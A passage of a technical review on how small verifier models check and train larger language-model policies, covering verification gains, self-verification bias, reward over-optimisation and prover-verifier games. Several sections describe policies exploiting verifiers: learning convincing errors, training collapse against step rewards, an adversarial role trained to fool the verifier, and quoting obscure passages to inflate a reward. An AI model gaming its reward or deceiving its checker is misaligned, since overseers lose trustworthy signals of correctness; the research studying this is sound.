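The last step uses TPR − A = (1 − p) × (TPR − F). The other factors in the gain are positive as long as the generator is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the gain is positive exactly when the verifier accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones, which is the same as having a balanced accuracy above 50%. Qwen2.5-7B's balanced accuracy on the steps in Hard2Verify is just under 50%, so filtering with it would slightly lower the share of correct steps.

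A positive gain can still be tiny. The table uses invented accuracies, a TPR of 0.9, and the two TNRs that Zhou and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-72B: 0.68 on errors by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.17 on errors by Qwen3-32B.

| Generator's accuracy | TNR | Precision | Gain in points | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 21 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 2 | 40 |
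| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.907 | 0.7 | 10 |

The gain shrinks from 21 points with the weak generator in the top row to 0.7 with the strong one in the bottom row. The smaller room for improvement explains only part of this. At the higher TNR, the verifier would still gain 6 of the 10 available points, but the drop in TNR reduces that to 0.7.

The formula overestimates accuracy if problems differ in difficulty, because it pools all of them. Suppose the generator with accuracy 0.6 always solves half of the problems and solves the other half 20% of the time. With a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.68, the pooled precision is still 0.81. But sampling until the verifier accepts a solution gives 100% accuracy on the easy half and only 41% on the hard half, an average of 71%. The gain is then 11 points, about half the predicted 21, because the system has to answer every problem, including those where most accepted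 solutions are wrong.

Lu and colleagues compared the measure's predictions with results from resampling, using 144 generator-verifier pairs and up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher predicted gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger at ten attempts than at three. This shows that the measure ranks pairs well, but the correlation could be high even if every predicted gain were too large.

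### Checking its own family

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Each verifier reasoned in writing and gave one verdict on a whole solution rather than on each step. The study compared how models checked their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from other families.

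Gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own solutions, somewhat larger when they checked solutions from the same family, and largest across families. Better solvers didn't gain more from checking their own solutions. They accepted wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family more often than weaker solvers did, and wrong solutions from other families slightly less often.

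This may be partly because reasoning models check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues found phrases like "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, a further check by the same model would add little.

The comparison between families is flawed, though, because the generators differ in strength across the three situations. When Qwen3 checks itself, the strong generator leaves little room for improvement, while many of the generators it checks from other families are weaker. Some of the advantage must come from that difference.

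A second analysis depends less on it. Lu and colleagues measured the text similarity between solutions from each pair of models, using the three smallest models from each of four families. Verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions were more similar to their own, and for pairs from different families the gain fell as similarity rose. *Verification Mirage*, which controlled for the strength of both models, also found that models are more likely to accept their own errors.

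This supports pairing a strong policy with a small verifier from another family, but the benefit may be modest. Lu and colleagues found that models get better at checking other families' answers as they get stronger, so the weakest verifiers gain least from this choice. Gains were also larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic, where an answer can be tested, than on factual questions, where checking takes much the same knowledge as answering.

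### Three grids of sizes

Three studies varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately and seem to disagree about small verifiers.

| Study | Sizes | Main comparison | Small verifier over a large generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues (2021) | 6B and 175B for both | One answer from a fine-tuned model | Still a large improvement |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 7B to 70B for both | Majority vote | Worse than the vote |
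| Liu and colleagues (2025) | Policies of 0.5B to 72B, verifiers of 1.5B to 72B | One answer and majority vote | "Strong" results for a 7B verifier over a 72B policy |

Cobbe and colleagues used GPT-3 models as both generators and outcome verifiers on grade-school math problems. A 175B generator with a 6B verifier did much better than a 6B generator with a 175B verifier. This shows that the generator's size mattered more than the verifier's, but not that the 6B verifier checked as well as the 175B one. The researchers suspected that their verifiers relied on coarse heuristics instead of checking solutions thoroughly.

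Different baselines explain most of the conflict with Math-Shepherd, since a verifier can easily beat a single answer and still lose to a majority vote. The 7B verifier from Wang and colleagues did both when paired with Mistral-7B after that model's policy training. Its choices were right 41.1% of the time on MATH500, 1.2 points below the majority vote. The policy got 33.0% with one answer per problem on the full MATH test, which they found to give results similar to MATH500. Compared with a single answer, the baseline Cobbe and colleagues used, the verifier therefore added about eight points. Combining it with the vote gave 43.5%, better than either alone.

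Wang and colleagues concluded that a verifier should be more powerful than the generator it checks, but a smaller verifier also helped in their experiments. On MATH, a PRM they trained from Llemma-34B, a mathematics model, beat majority voting by 5.1 points with Llama-2-70B as the generator and by 1.6 points with DeepSeek-67B. The gain was larger with Llama-2-70B, which was weaker than Llemma-34B on these problems. By majority vote, Llemma-34B solved 44.2% of them, compared with 39.4% for Llama-2-70B and 45.4% for DeepSeek-67B.

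Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because their models solved far fewer problems than current ones and their verifiers were trained on labels that were crude by later standards.

Liu and colleagues say in their conclusion that a 7B verifier could help a 72B policy, but they give no number there. The most likely reason it could help is that their verifiers were newer. Their best result for the 72B policy is 91.8% on MATH-500, compared with 87.2% for a majority vote. That result probably comes from the 72B verifier, because the same list gives 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, which is the score that policy reached with the 72B verifier. With a 7B verifier, Qwen2.5-7B reached 88.0%, still 4.4 points above a majority vote. The evidence that a modern 7B verifier beats a majority vote is therefore clear for a policy of its own size but weaker for one ten times larger.

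The three findings are compatible. Using a small verifier to choose among answers usually beats generating a single answer. Whether it also beats a majority vote depends on the verifier's quality, how much stronger the generator is, and whether the system lets the verifier overrule the vote completely.

### Why small policies gain more from search

Liu and colleagues found that search worked better than best-of-N for small Qwen2.5 policies and worse for large ones. Below 7B, best-of-N was better on easy problems and beam search was better on harder ones. Between 7B and 32B, the tree search variant did well on easy and medium problems, and beam search did well on hard ones. At 72B, best-of-N was best at every difficulty level. They explain that a large model reasons well enough not to need a verifier at every step.

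An invented example shows why. Suppose a solution has ten steps, any error ruins it, and search replaces each rejected step until the verifier accepts one. The verifier accepts 90% of correct steps. A small policy writes 70% of its steps correctly, and the verifier rejects half of the wrong ones. This raises the share of entirely correct solutions from 3% to 12%. A large policy writes 98% of its steps correctly, and the verifier rejects only 17% of the wrong ones because they are subtler. The share of correct solutions then rises only from 82% to 83%, while search still risks discarding good lines of reasoning and making the remaining solutions too similar for voting to help.

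The table shows how the benefit on MATH-500 changed with the policy's size. The "best method" column gives each policy's result with its best-performing strategy.

| Policy | One answer | Majority vote | Best method | Lead over vote | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 | 29.2 | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 7.4 | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 3.6 | 28% |
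| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 36% |

These leads are probably larger than they would be in practice, because Liu and colleagues define the best strategy for a problem as the one most likely to produce the known answer, which isn't available when the system is in use.

MATH-500 also provides little evidence about the largest policies. The 72B model answers correctly more than 80% of the time on 76.2% of the problems, which leaves about 120 where a verifier could make much difference. Its lead of 4.6 points over the vote is 23 problems, and the differences between best-of-N and search at this size may be smaller still. Best-of-N could come out ahead partly because the test is easy, and search might help a large policy again on problems as hard for it as MATH-500 is for a small one. The harder test in the study, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems. On it, Qwen2.5-7B reached 33.3%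 with a 7B verifier and 36.7% with a 72B verifier, a difference of one problem.

### A 7B verifier in place of GPT-4o

Zhou and colleagues asked when a weak verifier can replace a strong one for answer selection. They sampled 64 solutions per problem, kept those the verifier accepted, and measured the share that were correct. If the verifier rejected all 64, they kept all of them. Unlike the pooled measure of Lu and colleagues, this one averages over problems, so hard problems count as much as easy ones.

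One study compared Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as verifiers of mathematics solutions. The two helped about equally on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong generators, but the gains in those cases were small, at most about 10 points and often less. On easy problems, both verifiers accept correct solutions reliably and there are few wrong ones to remove. On the hardest problems, models that are better at solving are barely better at checking, and with strong generators both verifiers miss most of the errors. The 7B model falls behind GPT-4o on solutions to medium-difficulty problems from weak and medium-strength generators, where verification helps most.

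This weakens the case for a cheap verifier, because matching an expensive one doesn't show that it is useful. For a strong policy, the result suggests skipping this kind of one-pass check or paying for a different kind, rather than replacing the 7B verifier with GPT-4o.

A good verifier can help a weaker generator more than a stronger one. With GPT-4o as the verifier, Gemma-2-9B went from 10.3 points behind Gemma-2-27B to 2.5 points behind on 181 problems of moderate difficulty. Over whole datasets, verification usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. But these comparisons measure the average quality of the accepted solutions. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare verification with a majority vote over the same 64 solutions, which would also have improved on a single answer and needed no verifier.

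### A 1.5B verifier over growing generators

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, kept one small verifier and enlarged the generator. Their verifier has 1.5 billion parameters and outputs a single score for a whole solution, so it is an outcome verifier. They trained it in three stages:

1. They sampled one solution to each of 32,000 mathematics problems from each of ten reasoning models.
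2. They labelled the solutions by final answer and dropped every problem on which all ten were right or all ten were wrong, which left 11,420 groups.
3. They trained the verifier to score each correct solution above each incorrect one.

The verifier reads only the generator's solution, not the long private reasoning that precedes it. The table shows accuracy with a 32B generator distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 32 sampled solutions per problem.

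| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

*Pessimistic verification* gives each answer the average score of its solutions and subtracts a penalty for having few of them:

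average score − 0.5 × ln N ÷ (number of solutions with that answer + 1)

In the fraction example with ten solutions, the answer 21, which only one solution gives, falls from 0.90 to 0.32. The answer 7, which five solutions give, ends at 0.15, and 14 is chosen with the highest value, 0.47.

Choosing the answer that the 1.5B verifier scored highest, known as best-of-N, did worse than majority voting on all three mathematics tests, while using the scores only to adjust the vote did slightly better. Montgomery and colleagues repeated the experiment on the AIME with distilled generators of 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The two methods that combined the verifier's scores with the vote beat majority voting at every size, while best-of-N fell far behind it with large pools of candidate answers. A verifier with a twentieth of the generator's parameters can therefore be useful if its scores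 are combined with the vote. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues paired a 7B verifier with a 34B generator, a weighted vote helped and best-of-N hurt.

The improvements are small and less certain than they look. The published margins of error are about half a point, but they come from repeatedly drawing 32 solutions from a fixed pool, so they don't account for the choice of problems. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the lead of 2.5 points on AIME 2025 is less than one problem. The lead of 2.1 points on GPQA is stronger evidence because it comes from a larger test in subjects the verifier wasn't trained on.

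The experiment also favours the verifier, which started from the smallest distilled model in the generator's family and was trained partly on that family's solutions. This avoided the mismatch that hurt older PRMs. The verifier might score solutions from another developer's generator less accurately.

Its main advantage is that it is fast and uses little computation. Scoring 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 1.7 seconds, compared with about 24 minutes to generate them, and used 2% as much computation. Montgomery and colleagues found that checking each solution once with Heimdall, a 32B generative verifier, took about 1.5 times as much computation as generating all the solutions.

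When both systems had the same total time budget, the faster verifier left almost all of it for generating more solutions. With Heimdall checking each solution twice, the combined methods were ahead for budgets under 22.5 minutes per problem on a single graphics processor. Above that, extra solutions helped little, and the generative verifier overtook them. The faster verifier's advantage should last longer as the policy grows, because its checks take the same time while each solution that Heimdall gives up to make room for its own checks takes longer to generate.

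## Training a stronger policy on a smaller verifier's scores

When a system uses a verifier only to choose among answers, the policy and its mix of errors stay the same. Reinforcement learning uses the verifier's score as the policy's reward, so high-scoring solutions become more common. If the verifier wrongly accepts some kind of solution, the policy learns to write more of that kind.

As an invented example, suppose that 60% of a policy's solutions to a problem are correct, 39% contain an obvious error and 1% contain a convincing error. The verifier scores them 0.80, 0.20 and 0.95, respectively. In a standard idealization, training multiplies each solution's probability by e^(strength × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

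| Training strength | Correct | Obvious error | Convincing error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 93% | 0.1% | 7% | 0.81 |
| 30 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.89 |
| 50 | 3% | 0% | 97% | 0.95 |

Training helps at first by removing obvious errors, but later does harm because the verifier scores convincing errors higher than correct solutions. The average score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the harm begins. Best-of-10 with the original policy would pick a convincing error only when the ten samples included one, about 10% of the time.

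### One training step on step scores

In a common form of reinforcement learning, each training step works like this:

1. The policy writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. The verifier scores every step.
3. The training program combines the step scores into one reward per solution.
4. It subtracts the group's average reward. The difference is the solution's *advantage*.
5. It makes every word of the solutions with a positive advantage more likely, and every word of the others less likely.

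Suppose the policy writes two three-step solutions to the fraction problem introduced earlier. One is correct and the other makes the error in step 2. The verifier judges each step on its local logic, so it accepts step 3 of the faulty solution whether or not it catches the error in step 2. The reward in the table is the product of the step scores.

| Case | Solution | Step scores | Reward | Advantage |
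|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier catches the slip | Correct | 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.65 | +0.28 |
| | Faulty | 0.90, 0.10, 0.90 | 0.08 | −0.28 |
| Verifier misses the slip | Correct | 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| | Faulty | 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.77 | +0.06 |

One wrong score reverses the update for all six steps, including the three in the correct solution, whose scores haven't changed. Using the lowest step score as the reward also reverses the update (0.80 against 0.90). Many systems also divide the advantages by their spread within the group, which would make the small reversed gap affect the update as much as the large correct one.

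*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits this spread by giving each step its own reward, the sum of its score and the scores of all later steps. In the example, when the verifier misses the slip, the rewards for steps 1 and 2 of the faulty solution rise (from 1.90 to 2.75 and from 1.00 to 1.85), while the reward for step 3 stays at 0.90. The verifier's mistake now spreads to earlier steps but not later ones, though it still affects the correct solution through the group average.

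Their method then compares each step with the group average. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy gains nothing from a style that raises or rescales all of these rewards equally. The proof doesn't cover an error that the verifier accepts in one solution, because that changes some rewards and not others. If step scores run from 0 to 1, summing them also means the policy could increase its total reward by writing more steps. Zheng and colleagues describe PRMs as more open to this length exploitation than outcome rewards.

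The stronger protection in *VeriGate* is a rule about when to use the PRM. If a program that checks final answers finds both right and wrong solutions in the group, only the program's results count. The PRM takes over when every solution is wrong, because the answer check can't be used to rank them. This happens often on hard problems. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of getting all eight attempts wrong. For a 7B policy, every sampled solution was wrong on 79% of the problems in the harder of two datasets. The PRM then only ranks wrong solutions against each other, and the method still needs problems with known answers.

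### The over-optimisation law of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a policy can optimise an imperfect score before further optimisation does harm. Their reward models scored whole responses to everyday instructions by predicting which ones people would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6B "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score.

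They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1) ÷ N, so best-of-1,000 has a d of about 2.4. The gold score R starts at 0 and follows

- best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)
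- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

α is roughly how fast the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at d = α ÷ (2β) for best-of-N. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β × d. If α is 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the reinforcement learning peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the peak score from 1.36 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula on data up to N = 1,000 and found that it still held up to N = 60,000. They say the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0.

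Reward model size mainly affected β, which fell smoothly as the model grew. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size. Training on a small reward model's scores therefore improves the policy about as much at first as training on a large one's, but the policy exploits the small model sooner. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and the reward models ranged from a 400th of that size to two and a half times that size.

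Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6B policy gained less from training than a 1.2B one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also nearly the same. This is encouraging for small verifiers, since one of the reward models compared had only 12 million parameters. But they tried only two policy sizes, and they warn that their scaling law may break down once policies are capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

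Gao and colleagues also found that penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point worked no better than stopping early. Retraining the reward model during training should work better, though they derived this from their formula and did not test it. If α and β stay constant, retraining it k times at equal intervals should add β × d × log k to the final gold score, or about 2.3 × β × d for ten rounds.

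*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes this work as its closest empirical predecessor, and notes that the earlier work found no explicit law for the amount of training data. Those earlier results concern preferences, though, and the gold standard was a model. A step verifier for mathematics has a more definite target, but it is an open question whether the same curves describe it.

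### Step rewards since then

Training directly on step scores can fail quickly, even when the verifier is larger than the policy. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two 14B PRMs on the same solutions. One learned from the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues. For the other, which used no labels, an ordinary 14B language model judged several solutions together and rated how plausible each position was for the first error, and the PRM learned to predict the plausible positions.

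They then trained three smaller policies using a reward close to the lowest step score in each solution. The table gives each policy's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks after training.

| Policy | Reward from final answers | PRM trained on human labels | PRM trained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Collapsed | 54.3 |
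| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Collapsed | 48.6* |

\* Tested at the last checkpoint before the policy began to exploit the verifier.

The PRM without labels raised accuracy one to four points more than final answers did. The PRM trained on human labels was easy to exploit, and training collapsed within 50 iterations for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for the 1.5B model. This fits the idea that a stronger policy finds a verifier's weaknesses faster, an effect Gao and colleagues didn't see. But it is only one comparison, and it counts iterations rather than measuring divergence. The starred results are optimistic because choosing the last good checkpoint requires knowing when the exploitation started.

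The verifier that held up better in training may lag behind the best supervised PRMs on ProcessBench, as Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge. Rahman and colleagues found a similar mismatch between verifiers' benchmark scores and their usefulness as a reward.

Training on combined step scores also went wrong in *VeriGate*, where Agrawal and colleagues rewarded a policy with a single PRM score per solution. The PRM's scores rose while the share of correct answers stayed flat. They had already found that a good PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems, where many correct solutions scored low. When they used the PRM only on groups of solutions with no correct answer, average accuracy on six benchmarks improved by about 20% for a 1.5B policy and 12% for a 7B one.

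It is less clear whether the steps themselves improved. Agrawal and colleagues report better reasoning quality than with final-answer rewards alone. The accuracy figures from Gadetsky and colleagues measure only final answers, and a policy can get more answers right without reasoning more soundly. The verifier's own scores can't show whether the steps improved, because training has pushed those scores up. The most direct test is to have experts label steps from the policy before and after training, without knowing which are which.

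Both studies used PRMs at least as large as their policies, so neither tested whether a small step verifier can train a stronger policy. Evidence about much smaller verifiers comes from experiments in which the verifier scores whole solutions.

### Training a policy to be checkable

A developer can also make use of the policy's influence on the verifier by training the policy to write solutions that are easy for a small verifier to judge. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with models from the GPT-4 family. In its main experiment, the verifier was about a thousandth the size of the policy, measured by pretraining compute. The task was grade-school mathematics with known answers.

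OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility* first trained a policy only to get the right answer. The policy became accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible. The paper reports that people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging the heavily optimised solutions as judging less optimised ones.

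The alternative is a game played in rounds between the verifier and the policy (the "prover"). Kirchner and colleagues divided the problems into two halves so that the two models never trained on the same ones.

1. A new verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original policy and from the policies of all earlier rounds.
2. The policy trains against this verifier in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In an adversarial role, it earns the most for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
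3. The solutions from both roles go into the next verifier's training data.

The adversarial role trains the policy to find the verifier's weaknesses by deliberately over-optimising against its scores. An answer key labels the results, and the next verifier learns from them.

The verifiers became harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training separate policies only to exploit a verifier. These policies needed more training to succeed against later verifiers. When the verifier was a hundredth of the policy's size, no policy succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier from after the first round. Verifiers also got better at picking a correct solution from an even mix of correct and incorrect ones.

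The errors that still got past the verifier became subtler. GPT-4 rated short portions of the adversarial solutions, and the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating stayed low. So solutions from later rounds were mostly sound, with the flaw in one place. Strong generators make similar errors, with fewer surface flaws.

For the human study, Kirchner and colleagues assigned solutions to 75 people and collected 15,983 judgements. They excluded four people whose results were no better than chance. As the rounds went on, the participants judged the helpful role's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original policy's, and the trained policy solved many more problems than the original. In a smaller pilot study, the adversarial solutions became harder for people to judge, but Kirchner and colleagues consider the pilot's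 design flawed, partly because participants saw the rounds in order.

The policy ended up more accurate at solving problems than the original model but less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*. They suggest that one model could solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the checker. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* develops this idea by first training a solver for correctness alone, then training a "translator" to put the solver's fixed solution into a checkable form.

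This is good evidence that a policy can learn to write solutions for a much smaller verifier, but not that the verifier can supervise the policy on its own. Both the policy's reward and the verifier's training used an answer key to determine which solutions were correct. The labels covered whole solutions, so the study doesn't show whether a small verifier would find the faulty step. The problems were also easy enough that the small verifier may have been able to solve many of them.

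### Varying the verifier's size while the policy trains

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the game with verifiers of different sizes. They also ran a version in which the policy's reward was the verifier's score alone, with no answer key. In that version, each round continued until the policy's accuracy fell below 20%, and the next verifier trained on labelled solutions from the whole round.

| Verifier's size relative to the policy | Game with two roles | Verifier's score alone |
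|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable; weak policy with unclear solutions | Little benefit from more rounds |
| 1/1,000 | Works | Little benefit from more rounds |
| 1/300 to 1/100 | Works | Most benefit from more rounds |
| Equal | Strong policy with unclear solutions; verifier doesn't become more robust | Little benefit from more rounds |

When the policy was trained on the verifier's score alone, larger verifiers let it reach a higher peak accuracy before it collapsed. New rounds of training generally delayed the collapse, which fits the benefit of retraining that Gao and colleagues predicted. The solutions did not become measurably clearer to human readers, but that finding also comes from the flawed pilot study.

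Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the result at equal size was poor because a policy that closely resembles the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes, which makes it harder for the verifier to become robust. *Verification Mirage* also found that models tend to accept their own errors. This would favour a small verifier over a copy of the policy, up to the point where the verifier is too weak to check anything. The best size in this experiment isn't a general rule, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the training settings mainly for a verifier of 1/1,000.

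*LongR* varies the verifier's size with newer models, but its verifier doesn't judge correctness. The policy answers questions about long documents and quotes passages as it reasons. A frozen verifier measures how much easier each quotation is to predict with the question and document than without them:

reward = 1 − (surprise with the question and document ÷ surprise without them)

If a passage has an average surprise of 5 units per word without the document and 0.5 with it, the reward is 0.9. A common-sense sentence is easy to predict even without the document, so quoting it earns less. The policy also earns rewards for the right answer and format. The table gives accuracy on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents.

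| Verifier | 4B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (answer and format only) | 30.4 | 32.8 |
| 1.7B | 35.1 | 34.6 |
| 4B | 35.4 | 36.2 |
| 32B | 36.1 | 36.8 |

Increasing the verifier's size from 1.7B to 4B gives the 8B policy about three quarters of the benefit of a larger verifier, but gives the 4B policy only about a third. Nearly all of the 4B policy's improvement comes from having any verifier. These differences are hard to distinguish from noise. One trained 8B policy scored between 35.8 and 37.8 in three tests that differed only in their random seed, a wider range than the gain from 1.7B to 4B or from 4B to 32B. The benefit of the quotation reward is clearer, since all three scores are well above the 31.8 of a policy trained with the same prompt but without that reward.

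The experiment shows that a small model can provide a useful training signal when it estimates how predictable a passage is. It can't show that a 1.7B model is good enough to reward correct steps, because a verifier can recognize that a quotation comes from the document but still be unable to tell whether the conclusion follows from it.

A larger verifier doesn't fix every form of over-optimisation. *LongR* also trained policies with a reward based on the absolute drop in surprise instead of the fractional drop. It reports that the policy exploited this reward by quoting long-winded or obscure passages, which are more surprising to begin with and so allow a larger drop. The 8B policy trained this way scored 32.4, slightly below the policy with no quotation reward. The policy would have had the same incentive even if the verifier's estimates had been perfectly accurate.
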